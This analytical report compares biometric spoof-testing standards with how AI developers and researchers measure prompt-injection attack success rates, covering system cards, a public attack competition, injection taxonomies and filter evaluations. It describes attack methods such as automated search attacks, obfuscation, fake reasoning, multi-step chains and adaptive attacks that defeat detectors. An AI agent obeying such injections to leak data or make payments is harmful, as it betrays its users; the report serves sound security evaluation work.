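The strongest argument for Android's classes is that they limit the damage when a weak face unlock fails. Google told Which? that contactless payments above £45 require a Class 3 biometric or another secure method, such as a PIN. Most UK banking apps also refuse low-security face recognition, according to Speight. A thief with a photograph might read the owner's messages and use their email to reset passwords, but would usually need more than the photograph to make a large payment.

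Warnings also help owners who read them. STV News' *'Face unlock' feature can be tricked by photos on 60% of phones* reports that most phones that failed Which?'s test displayed a message about the limits of face recognition, but Which? found the warnings on 27 Motorola and OnePlus models inadequate.

There is less evidence that testing has removed weak products from the market. Jean Fang, a consultant at Fime, which sells independent spoof tests, argues in *Biometric authentication vs. AI threats* that such tests raise the minimum standard, and says that Android devices need third-party testing of their spoof acceptance rate. Google, however, told Which? that manufacturers are responsible for meeting the requirements. A manufacturer can also choose a lower class for a phone with weak face unlock and still sell it. In each year from 2023 to 2025, more than half the phones in Which?'s tests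 failed.

Testing may have stopped other weak products before anyone could buy them. FIDO's laboratories report failures only to the vendor and FIDO, so outsiders can't count how many products vendors fixed or abandoned after failing. Consumer tests don't measure this benefit because they cover only phones that went on sale.

The schemes have also responded to new attacks. FIDO lowered its acceptance limit and added deepfakes, and CEN produced a test for injection, but the response to injection was slow. Germany's BSI and the European Association for Biometrics were examining the problem in 2021, according to Biometric Update, about three years before CEN published its specification. If the ISO/IEC standard appears in 2027 as planned, the international response will have taken about six years.

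## How are prompt injection success rates reported today?

No standard like ISO/IEC 30107-3 exists for prompt injection, so AI developers choose their own attacks and ways of counting successes. Most of their figures appear in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. The cards contain useful evidence, but percentages from different cards rarely measure the same thing, even when the developers use the same benchmark.

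### Anthropic's four tests

Anthropic describes four tests of its model Claude Opus 5 in its July 2026 system card. Three of them use attacks or tools from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions to attack AI models. The agent operates a screen directly in the computer use test and reads web pages in the browser test. The figures below are for the model with extended thinking, meaning it reasons at length before acting.

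| | Gray Swan benchmark | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 1,130 attacks written by competition participants | Shade, Gray Swan's attack tool | Shade | professional red-teamers (people who attack systems to find weaknesses) |
| Scenarios | 28 | 40 | 14 | 129 |
| Attempts per scenario | up to 15 | 200 | 200 | 10 |
| Success per attempt, no added safeguards | 0.2% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
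| At least one success | 2.0% chance within 15 attempts | 13 of 40 scenarios | 1 of 14 | 11 of 129 |
| Success per attempt, with safeguards | not given | 0.18% | 0.25% | 0% |

The safeguards are separate from the model. Probes inspect whatever the agent fetches and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode, which Anthropic used in the browser test, adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions.

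In the coding test, Shade succeeded in only about 45 of 8,000 attempts (0.6%). But those successes were spread across 13 of the 40 scenarios, so an attacker with 200 attempts per scenario could hijack the agent in about a third of them.

The computer use test had nearly the same rate per attempt, 0.54%, but all 15 or so successes came from one of its 14 scenarios. Shade must therefore have succeeded in about 7.5% of its 200 attempts on that scenario, a weakness in the agent that the average hides.

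Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and presents its coding, computer use and browser tests as measures of adaptive attackers, who revise their attacks in response to the model. The coding test fits that description only partly, because Shade had practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models before Anthropic used it against Opus 5. An attacker that had practised on Opus 5 itself might have done better. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the red-teamers in the browser test revised their attacks against each model or wrote them beforehand.

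In other respects the tests favour the attacker. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and that they become easier to detect when they make repeated attempts.

Shade combines automated search with insights from people, but it doesn't replace a live human attacker. In an article on its browser defences, Anthropic says that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks. Its earlier system cards included results from a bounty programme in which people attacked the newest model directly. Anthropic was still setting up the programme for Opus 5 when it published that model's card, so the card has no such results.

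Unlike the benchmark that Shaw audited, the browser test uses only scenarios in which the agent always sees the attack, and a program checks whether the injection worked.

With auto mode on, none of the 1,290 browser attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the true rate would be about 0.2%. But ten attempts at one scenario may be no more independent than ten presentations of one mask in a spoof test. If all ten attempts at each scenario always had the same outcome, the upper bound would be 2.3%.

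The browser results also leave out a configuration that customers can use. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, where probes are always on, even when auto mode is off. It reports a rate for the model with no safeguards, a setup no Cowork user has, and a rate for auto mode, but none for probes alone. The equivalent in spoof testing would be to test a phone with its PAD removed and with an optional extra sensor, but not in its standard form.

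### Many figures for one model

In spring 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat compared developers' published results and highlighted those for Claude Opus 4.8, the model before Opus 5. Red-teamers had hijacked it in a browser in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Anthropic repeats the 31.5% in the Opus 5 card but reports 0.08% for Opus 4.8 with auto mode, which is one success in 1,290 attempts rather than the roughly six that a 0.5% rate would mean.

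The two lower figures may come from different safeguards or from separate test runs. Either way, "with safeguards" is too vague to identify what the testers attacked. VentureBeat warns that developers who build on Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's API don't get the product's safeguards, so neither of the lower figures applies to them.

Even without safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 depends heavily on the surface, meaning the kind of environment in which the agent works, and on whether extended thinking is on:

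| Successful attempts against Opus 4.8, no safeguards | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03% | 17.44% |
| Computer use | 7.14% | 6.21% |
| Browser | 31.5% | 17.8% |

Turning on thinking cut the attack success rate by more than half in coding but nearly doubled it in the browser. A customer who turned it on because of the coding result could make a browser agent easier to hijack. The red-teamers succeeded at least once in 81 of the 129 browser scenarios, or 63%. Someone could therefore accurately quote either 63% or 0.08% for the same model on the same scenarios, depending on whether they wanted to criticize the model or sell it.

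Small tests can also produce percentages that look more precise than they are. An earlier VentureBeat article on the February card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that attackers succeeded in computer use 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, which is the number of computer use scenarios in the Opus 5 test. If Anthropic used the same number for Opus 4.6, the apparent 21-point benefit of the safeguards was a difference of three scenarios.

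VentureBeat's spring comparison also included OpenAI's GPT-5.5. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI gave the model a single robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, which link it to other services. A higher score is better, so if the score is the share of attacks resisted, 3.7% succeeded. That rate can't be compared with Anthropic's 31.5%, because the attacks, the surface and the attacker's chance to adapt all differed.

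The same score does show a change between OpenAI's models. The previous model, GPT-5.4-thinking, scored 0.998. If we read both scores the same way, successful attacks rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, an eighteen-fold increase that is easy to miss when both scores are close to 1.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) no longer includes the connectors test. OpenAI dropped it because recent models resisted nearly all its attacks. Anthropic had likewise retired an older Gray Swan benchmark. Replacing easy tests keeps results informative, but buyers then can't follow one measure from model to model.

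OpenAI now uses its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23%, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about eighteen. OpenAI averages the result over individual queries to the model. In its section on prompt injection, it doesn't give the number of attempts per scenario, break the result down by surface or state whether safeguards were on.

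OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra to resist injections, so the test may partly measure how well the model learned to handle one attacker. OpenAI guarded against this problem in its fixed tests of jailbreaks (prompts that users write to get harmful help) by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. It doesn't mention a similar precaution for prompt injection. FIDO's tests raise a similar doubt because FIDO sends vendors its recipes.

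The card's other main result comes from Gray Swan, which tested Astra in coding, computer use and tool use (calling other software, such as an email service). The attacks aimed at harmful actions such as stealing or destroying data and making unauthorised payments. An attacker had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts.

Anthropic gives 2.0% for Opus 5 on what appears to be the same benchmark, also within 15 attempts. But the two developers used different sets of attacks and treated safeguards differently:

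| | Anthropic's card | OpenAI's card |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1,130, from the first quarter of 2026 | 1,810, from the first quarter and April 2026 |
| Safeguards | off for Claude; other models as offered to the public | on for Astra |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

The two cards' results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, differ by seven percentage points. The extra attacks are the most likely reason, although Sol may also have had different safeguards in the two tests.

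Sol can serve as a rough baseline for comparing Opus 5 and Astra. Opus 5's injection success rate is a tenth of Sol's, while Astra's is just under a third of Sol's, which suggests that Opus 5 is harder to hijack than Astra. This is weak evidence, because the attacks that only OpenAI's test included might be unusually effective against Opus 5. A fair comparison would use the same attacks against both models and state which safeguards were in place.

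Gray Swan's selection of attacks can also put some models at a disadvantage. The benchmark contains attacks that already worked in a competition, and Anthropic says results for Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't directly comparable because that model took part in the competition. A laboratory would create the same bias if it tested several phones with only masks that had already fooled one of them.

### Google's method and Meta's filters

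Google has described one of its tests in more detail than Anthropic or OpenAI have described theirs. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an agent that can read and send email. Testers give it an invented conversation in which the user has mentioned private information, such as a passport number. The user then asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the private information to the attacker's address.

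Google uses three automated attacks to write the email:

- Actor Critic uses a second AI model to propose injections. The system under attack returns the probability that each one would succeed, and the second model uses this to improve the next version.
- Beam Search starts with a plain request for the information, adds random fragments of text, and keeps those that raise the probability of success.
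- Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) also revises its wording repeatedly, but it sees only the system's written replies.

Google then measures the success rate over many different conversations. The attacker doesn't know what a conversation contains, so a successful email has to extract whatever private information is there. This is harder than making the agent misbehave in some general way, and probably closer to the situation of a real attacker who doesn't know the user.

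Actor Critic and Beam Search need probabilities that many outside attackers can't see, so a 30% success rate for Beam Search would mean something different from 30% for TAP. Of the developers' methods, Google's is the closest to a spoof test with defined species, because Google names the attacks and describes what each one can observe. But the test covers only one kind of harm, and wouldn't show whether an email could make the agent delete files.

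The description contains no results. SecurityWeek reported that in Google DeepMind's research, TAP's success rate in an email scenario fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Both models are now old, but the comparison is useful because the type of attack and the scenario stayed the same. It also shows why a developer shouldn't report only the improvement, since TAP still succeeded more than half the time against Gemini 2.5. For Gemini 3, VentureBeat found only a claim of greater resistance, without a number.

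Meta has published results for filters that developers can place around a model. According to VentureBeat, the filters cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 user tasks. This result doesn't show how often an attack would succeed against another Meta model or on another surface.

### A public competition

Gray Swan collected the attacks for its benchmark through the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the public competition that *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes. Over three weeks, 464 participants attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The competition had 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved tool use, 15 coding and 8 computer use.

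Participants had only one turn to succeed, but they had more information than most real attackers. They could see the conversation in which their text would appear and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Gray Swan also asked developers to turn off any filters around their models, and it turned off thinking for most models, so the results describe models in an unusual configuration.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. There were 271,588 attempts in total after duplicates were removed. The abstract rounds this to 272,000, as does Dziemian (2026) in a Gray Swan post, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. The paper's introduction gives "240K+", which is consistent with the exact count but may be left over from an earlier count.

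The choice of denominator matters much more than this discrepancy. Participants saw the agent's response to each attempt before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, and 12.8% of these succeeded, compared with 3.2% of all attempts. The published rates use all attempts, so every unsubmitted attempt counts as a failure. Most of these probably did fail, since participants had a reason to submit anything that seemed to work.

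Requiring an attack to stay hidden from the user also affects the comparison between models. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply met conditions such as concealing the attack. The other nine used only one of these checks. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those attempts also met the conditions on the reply. For Opus 4.5, under a quarter of the attempts with a harmful action met them, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of all attempts. Gemini's published rate is 17 times that of Opus 4.5, but its rate of harmful actions is about eight times as high.

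Gray Swan is more independent than a developer testing its own model, but it sells attack testing and monitoring, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper. Gray Swan did hide the models' names from participants, which made it harder for them to favour or target a particular company.

According to Dziemian, developers receive the attacks on their own models so they can train defences, while Gray Swan holds back other attacks for future tests. This is better than giving developers the whole test, but a later score may still partly reflect training on the attacks a developer received.

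### Why a crowd's average isn't an attacker's success rate

The competition's 0.5% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 is an average over beginners and experts, who made different numbers of attempts and chose which models and scenarios to attack. It therefore doesn't measure a skilled attacker's chance of success.

Suppose 90 beginners and 10 experts each make 100 attempts against one model. Beginners succeed 1% of the time and experts 20%, so together they succeed in 290 of 10,000 attempts, or 2.9%, which describes neither group. If another 100 beginners join, the average falls to about 2%, although the model is no safer.

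The average also combines attempts made while developing an attack with attempts that repeat a working one. An expert might fail 95 times while developing an injection and then succeed five times in a row with the finished version. The competition would record a success rate of 5%, but anyone who copied the finished text could do much better. European evaluators of spoof attacks treat these as two separate stages, called identification and exploitation.

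In a follow-up experiment, Gray Swan reran 2,679 successful attacks. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, attacks that had succeeded against a Claude or GPT model succeeded against the same model again at least half the time. Opus 4.5 had resisted 99.5% of the original attempts, but an attacker who reused a successful text in the same scenario had about an even chance or better of succeeding again.

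Stronger attackers also produced much higher rates in a separate Gray Swan benchmark of the same model, which The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes. The table shows five results for Opus 4.5, none of which contradicts the others:

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Competition: successful attempts | 0.5% |
| Competition: scenarios with at least one success | 35% (13 of 37) |
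| All 2,679 selected attacks, rerun against it | 2.5% |
| Separate benchmark: one "very strong" attack | 4.7% |
| Separate benchmark: at least one success in 100 attempts | 63% |

(The second row has 37 scenarios because Gray Swan left the four from the competition's opening round out of its results.)

The competition is better evidence for ranking models than for estimating risk. Most models faced between 130 and 160 participants, and attack success rates had no clear relationship to that number, so the large differences between models are less likely to be due to some facing more attackers. But an average over 464 volunteers can't tell a company deciding whether to let an agent read its customers' emails what an attacker with a given level of skill and number of attempts could do.

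### Checking the reports against the biometric model

The biggest gap in all these reports is how much the defenses disrupt legitimate use. Auto mode stopped every browser attack on Opus 5, but in its section on prompt injection, Anthropic doesn't report how often auto mode or the probes interrupted ordinary work. OpenAI says its training preserves Astra's ability to complete legitimate tasks, but it doesn't give a task failure rate beside the 99.79%. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI measures whether Astra refuses harmless requests, which is different from failing to finish a task because a filter mistook a normal email for an attack.

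Google DeepMind (2025) similarly said that training Gemini to ignore injections had not significantly harmed its performance on normal tasks. FIDO's format would instead require a failure rate at the tested settings.

Developers also tend to divide their results by surface instead of by kind of attack, so a buyer learns where the agent was working but not how the attacker tried to deceive it. A spoof laboratory that did the same might report one rate for phones and another for door locks without mentioning whether it used photographs or masks.

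| Part of the biometric model | Anthropic, Opus 5 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google, published method | Arena paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named kind of attack | No: results by surface | Only direct or indirect | Yes: three automated attacks | Yes: 27 strategies, identified afterwards |
| Stated attacker effort | Partly: tool and attempts, but no skill level or budget | Partly: attempts for the Gray Swan test only | Partly: what each attack can observe | Partly: information and access, but mixed skill and effort |
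| Rate for each kind | No: one for each surface | No, apart from direct and indirect | No rates in the description | Yes, for the strategies |
| Harm to legitimate tasks at the same setting | No | No | No | No |
| Pass mark checked by an independent laboratory | No pass mark; Gray Swan supplied attacks or tools for three tests | No pass mark; Gray Swan ran one test | No pass mark; Google runs the test | No pass mark; Gray Swan ran the competition with developers' help |

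## Can prompt injections be sorted into kinds that a test can cover?

A spoof laboratory can report a rate for each attack species because all the fakes in a species are made the same way. The equivalent for prompt injection would be an attack family, a group of injections built by one method that differ only in the agent they target and the action they request. Such families exist, but they are much narrower than the categories most researchers use, and attackers can combine, reword and replace them far more quickly than they could make new masks.

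### Four ways to sort injections

Suppose an email claims to come from the user's manager and tells an agent to forward a contract to an outside address. An attacker's software wrote it after trying 200 other versions. Researchers could sort this injection in four ways:

| Sorted by | It belongs with | Equivalent in spoof testing |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | other false claims of authority | masks made by the same recipe |
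| Channel | other injections in emails | fakes shown to the same kind of sensor |
| Attacker's goal | other attempts to steal documents | fakes used by thieves who want the same thing |
| Generating method | other text from the same software | fakes from the same workshop |

Of the ways to sort injections, only technique comes close to describing a recipe for making one. An email can carry any kind of injection, and the same text could also appear on a web page. Sorting by goal has the same problem. *PIArena* (2026), a testing platform, divides its injected tasks equally among phishing, content promotion, access denial and infrastructure failure, but an attacker could use the same persuasive wording for any of them. Software that generates attacks may produce a polite request in one run and gibberish in the next.

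The result can also depend on the channel through which an injection reaches the model. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested a DeepSeek model that resisted all 24 injections stored in its memory but obeyed all eight that arrived in a tool's output. Testing either channel alone would have been misleading. A report therefore needs to include the channel as well as the family, just as a spoof report includes the sensor.

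### How narrow a family has to be

In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) sort injections into six classes, which they divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Each class covers one thing an attacker can change without changing the request itself.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmark templates | Competition templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | the instruction, for example by adding emphasis | 99% | 99% |
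| Structural spoofing | where the text seems to come from | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | how easily a filter can read the text | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | the reason to comply | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | the situation or role | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | the form of the reply | 8% | 12% |

A template is an attack text with a gap for the attacker's request. The benchmark column covers 4,663 templates from 13 benchmarks. The other column covers a sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked an email assistant that had working defences. Obfuscation was rare in the benchmarks but common in the competition, so a test with the benchmarks' mix of attacks would underrepresent a technique that attackers use against real filters.

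These classes are too broad to serve as families. Obfuscation includes encoding, translating and rewording a text, and a filter that can decode encoded text may miss translated or reworded text. A spoof-testing laboratory would have the same problem if it reported a single rate for paper and silicone masks.

Most injections also belong to several classes. Only 38% of the benchmark templates belong to a single class, and the median template uses three techniques. If a laboratory counts an injection under all three, one success raises three rates, and the laboratory cannot tell from those rates which technique was responsible.

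A buyer may learn little from success rates for broad kinds of attack, as the Gray Swan competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* illustrates. The average attempt combined about four of the competition's 27 strategies. Attempts using the most successful strategy, which inserts fake reasoning for the model to continue, worked 4.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% for all attempts. Differences in participants' skill may have hidden a larger effect.

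Individual templates are much closer to species. Damianakis and Psounis found that the 2,000 templates from one benchmark, ASB, contain the same 400 tool names in different wrappers, which implies five wrappers. Each wrapper is a recipe in which only the tool changes. ASB's 2,000 attacks therefore represent five recipes, fewer than the fourteen represented by the 210 fakes in a FIDO test, so the number of attacks is a poor measure of coverage.

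Competition entrants sometimes create families of attacks without planning to. When Gray Swan grouped successful attacks by similarity of wording, the largest group had 63 attacks, all written by one participant from a template that presents the conversation as a simulation. With small changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. These figures don't give a success rate because the group excludes failed attempts, but a laboratory could calculate one by running the template in every scenario.

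A laboratory could give each injection a single label by treating each fixed combination of techniques as a separate family. The list of families would be long, however, because the benchmark templates alone contain 631 different combinations.

### Why the user's task matters

A change in the user's request can turn an injection into a different kind of attack, or make it no longer an attack, whereas a mask is the same kind of attack whichever person it depicts.

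*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. An agent that sends the report has obeyed an injection if the user only asked for a summary, but has acted correctly if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions.

Which defence works can also depend on how the injection relates to the user's task. Suppose an invoice contains an instruction to pay a criminal's account. If the user asked only for a summary, the payment is an extra action, and a defence that limits the agent to approved actions can block it. If the user asked the agent to pay the invoice, the payment is approved and the attack changes only the account number, so the same defence may miss it. A family should therefore specify the injection's relation to the task as well as how the attacker wrote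 it.

Chang and colleagues describe injections with nine properties, such as whether the user can see the text, whether the attack is split across several sources, and whether it tries to change the agent's memory. Each property has two possible values, so there are 512 combinations. Testing them all would be difficult, so Chang and colleagues check whether existing benchmarks include every pair of values from different properties. Of the 144 possible pairs, 19 (13%) appear in none of the nine benchmarks they examined, a gap that the benchmarks' size wouldn't reveal. Of the 36 pairs that combine two of the less common values, 15 (42%) are missing.

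### Reporting the worst family

Once a laboratory has chosen its families, it can follow ISO/IEC's rule and report the result for the worst one as well as the average. The worst result matters because an attacker can use any attack and needs only one to succeed, which is the same reason *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) gives for testing many attacks.

For example, Wang (2026), in *AttackEval*, wrote 25 prompts in each of ten categories and tried them on a simulated email assistant, first with no defence and then with three increasingly elaborate filters. The keyword filter blocks familiar attack phrases, the pattern filter also looks for signs such as encoded text, and the intent filter adds a check on the text's purpose. The averages below are calculated from Wang's rates for the ten categories.

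| Prompts that got through | Keyword filter | Pattern filter | Intent filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten categories | 56% | 43% | 36% |
| Role impersonation | 68% | 28% | 12% |
| Obfuscation (the worst category) | 84% | 72% | 76% |

The intent filter has the best average, but the pattern filter has the best result for the worst category. They differ there by only one prompt, since 19 of the 25 obfuscated prompts passed the intent filter and 18 passed the pattern filter. Wang also describes the intent filter as the pattern filter with an extra check, which shouldn't let more attacks through. The pattern filter may therefore be no better, but the intent filter's better average doesn't help against an attacker who uses obfuscation.

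In Wang's tests, a prompt only had to get past the filter to count as a success. The assistant was a rule-based simulation, so no language model had to follow the prompt. Wang's success rates are therefore closer to APCER, the PAD's miss rate, than to IAPAR.

Wang also gives a success rate of 97.6% for obfuscation combined with an emotional appeal, but calculated this figure rather than measuring it. The calculation starts with 87%, the rate if the combined text passes whenever either part would pass alone, and adds a bonus of 11 percentage points. It is also plausible that the text passes only if the filter misses both parts, since combining them gives the filter two things to detect. If the misses were independent, the rate would be 0.76 × 0.44, or 33%. Laboratories would have to test combinations directly.

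### Finding where an attack stops

Even a success rate for one family on one channel may not show why attacks fail. Wang and Zhang put a unique marker in each injection and tracked it through four stages in a chain of two agents: the first agent reads the marker on a web page, the first agent saves it in a summary in shared memory, the second agent reads it from that memory, and the second agent includes it in the report it sends.

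With GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek in both roles, the marker reached the last stage every time. With Claude Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 4.5, the marker never reached the memory in 40 runs, because the first agent left it out of the summary. A 0% success rate wouldn't have shown whether the first agent dropped the instruction or the second refused to follow it.

The distinction matters to anyone who mixes models. In a small follow-up test, the attack succeeded in about two-thirds of runs when another model wrote the memory and Claude Haiku only read it. Each combination had only three runs, so this isn't a reliable rate, but it suggests that the earlier 0% depended on Claude's position in the chain. These models are now old.

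DeepSeek's overall rate shows another problem with averages. It was 25%, or 17 successes in 68 runs, but the runs were unevenly divided:

| Test | Successful attacks on DeepSeek |
|---|---|
| Injection already in memory | 0 of 24 |
| Injection in a tool's output | 8 of 8 |
| Injection passed between two agents | 8 of 8 |
| Injection that first seeks higher permissions | 1 of 28 |

If each test had been run the same number of times, DeepSeek's average would have been about 51%, making it look twice as vulnerable without any change in its behaviour.

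### Which injections should count

Android's rule that a fake must be able to pass with PAD switched off could apply to prompt injection too. An attack would then count only if it works on an undefended agent. Otherwise a tester could lower any success rate by adding useless attacks.

An experiment by Chang and colleagues shows why this rule is needed. They ran 40 attack cases from the AgentDojo benchmark against GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, with and without added defences. A second model, GPT-5.6-Terra, then wrote a new variant of each case, and they repeated the test.

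| Defence | How it works | Original cases that succeeded | New variants that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 0 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| CaMeL | keeps planning separate from untrusted text | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| MELON | checks whether the agent acts the same way without the user's task | 0 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| DeBERTa detector | classifies text with a small model | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| PromptArmor | uses a language model to remove injections | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

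The makers of any of these defences could truthfully advertise a 0% attack success rate on the original cases. The figure would not be evidence that the defence works, because the attacks also failed without any added defence.

Under the same rule, 33 of the 40 variants would be invalid, because only seven worked on the agent without added defences. If PromptArmor's three failures were all among those seven, it let through 43% of the valid attacks, compared with 7.5% of all the variants.

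Eight variants succeeded with MELON, so at least one of them must have failed without it. This may be chance, since a model can respond differently to the same text. A tester applying the rule should therefore try an injection several times before rejecting it.

The experiment also supports FIDO's practice of reporting errors for honest users. The DeBERTa detector and PromptArmor stopped the same number of variants, but the agent completed 90% of its users' tasks with PromptArmor and only 40% with the detector. CaMeL stopped the most attacks, but the agent completed only 27.5% of the tasks with it.

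A harder problem is deciding what "undefended" means. A tester can switch off a phone's PAD and leave its face comparison working, and can also switch off an agent's filter. But a tester can't switch off the training that developers give models to resist injections. The rule therefore works well for added defences, where the tester can compare the same agent with and without them.

To test a model's own resistance, a laboratory would need to check that each attack works on a less resistant model, much as FIDO's laboratories check a fake on another system that has no PAD. But a text can work on one model and fail on another. In Gray Swan's transfer test, the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded against other models only 44% to 81% of the time. A laboratory that checked attacks on one of those other models could have discarded between a fifth and just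 over half of the attacks known to work on Claude Opus 4.5.

A better version of the rule would apply only to failed attacks, since an attack that succeeds against the agent under test is already known to work. A failed attack should count only if it has worked on at least one of several reference agents. This would exclude useless text without discarding attacks that happen to work on only one model.

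### How text differs from masks and moulds

Text attacks take much less work to test than biometric spoofs. The Android Open Source Project estimates that a spoof test with ten people, at 30 seconds per attempt, would take about 200 hours to reach a margin of error of two percentage points. Gray Swan's transfer test ran up to 2,679 attacks against each of 15 models, about 39,000 runs in total. A person would need about 327 hours to present that many fakes at 30 seconds each, plus time to make them.

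Using text also removes a major source of disagreement between laboratories. Two teams may make silicone fingers of different quality or hold them differently, but they can run exactly the same stored text. Their results may still differ because the model's responses vary, but repeating the test can reduce the difference.

New attacks are also easy to generate. GPT-5.6-Terra produced an acceptable variant for 35 of the 40 AgentDojo cases on its first attempt and for the other five within three attempts. A laboratory could use this method to refresh its tests regularly.

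Attackers can also produce new variants with little effort. Someone with a recipe for a silicone finger still has to buy materials, practise, and obtain the victim's fingerprint, whereas someone with a working prompt injection template only has to insert a new request, and can ask a model to reword it. According to *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), filters that search for particular strings fail when two attacks have the same structure but no words in common. A product could therefore stop every stored text in a family and still be vulnerable to a reworded one.

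The structure of attacks is also changing. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses injections as a form of malware, describes how attacks grew from two or three stages in 2023 to as many as five. In *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), 417 of 479 attacks (87%) on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex took at least three steps, passing through files, memory or other agents before the harmful action. The researchers selected for multi-step attacks, so the figure doesn't show how common they are, but a list of attack families based on one-step attacks would miss them.

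### Can any list be good enough?

Damianakis and Psounis argue that the texts useful for prompt injection follow a fairly small number of strategies. They compared their six classes with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that required a seventh class. One objection to listing kinds of injection is the number of possible texts. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁵⁰, sequences of 50 tokens. However, most of these sequences are gibberish, so their number doesn't show that the useful ones need a long list of strategies.

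Damianakis and Psounis's rules place even a plain command under instruction manipulation, so almost any injection will fit one of their six classes. A laboratory could test all six and still miss the wording that works. If it defines classes narrowly enough to resemble the species in biometric testing, it can no longer list them all. Damianakis and Psounis accept that their classes are provisional, and Chang and colleagues don't claim that their nine properties are complete.

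Biometric testers face the same difficulty, since FIDO's fourteen species are a tiny fraction of what ISO/IEC considers possible. The Android Open Source Project's face test covers fakes that copy the owner's face but not attacks that use LEDs or specially designed patterns. The project considers it plausible that researchers will make such attacks work, and plans to revise the test if they do. Spoof results are still useful because they show whether a product stops the listed attacks, and a product that fails against a known attack has a weakness.

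An incomplete list can therefore support a limited claim about prompt injection too, but that claim will go out of date sooner. Attackers can use a new injection the day it is published, whereas a new mask recipe spreads only as fast as people can learn to make the mask. A laboratory that updated its list only every few years would mostly measure whether developers had dealt with old attacks. That would still be useful, because old attacks are the easiest for an unskilled attacker to find and copy.

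## How could attacker effort be graded for prompt injection?

An attack family describes how someone built an injection, but not how much effort they put in. One tester might paste a published text into an email once, while another uses software to rewrite the text 800 times until it works. Both could report a success rate for the same family. Spoof testers avoid this confusion by scoring attack potential or by limiting the attacker's time, skill and equipment. The equivalent for prompt injection would be an attacker tier, which defines the skill, knowledge, access, number of attempts and budget a tester may use.

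### How much effort changes the result

In CAISI's hijacking study, the strongest attack already available for the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and testers from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) then wrote new attacks for the specific model under test, developing them on a random sample of user tasks from a simulated workplace. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had set aside, so tuning for particular tasks can't explain its success. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the environment the victim's agent works in.

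*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on 100 cases, half involving directly harmful actions and half involving data theft. The attacker had full access to the model and its defences, so software could calculate which changes to the text would help most. Every adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time, although one of the two agents had obeyed only 9% of the original injections even without a defence. A detector that had flagged 61% of the original injections flagged 1% of the adapted ones against one agent and 10% against the other. Both agents ran on small open models that are now old, and outsiders rarely get this much access to a commercial model. The study is therefore better evidence about the defences than about the risk from a typical attacker.

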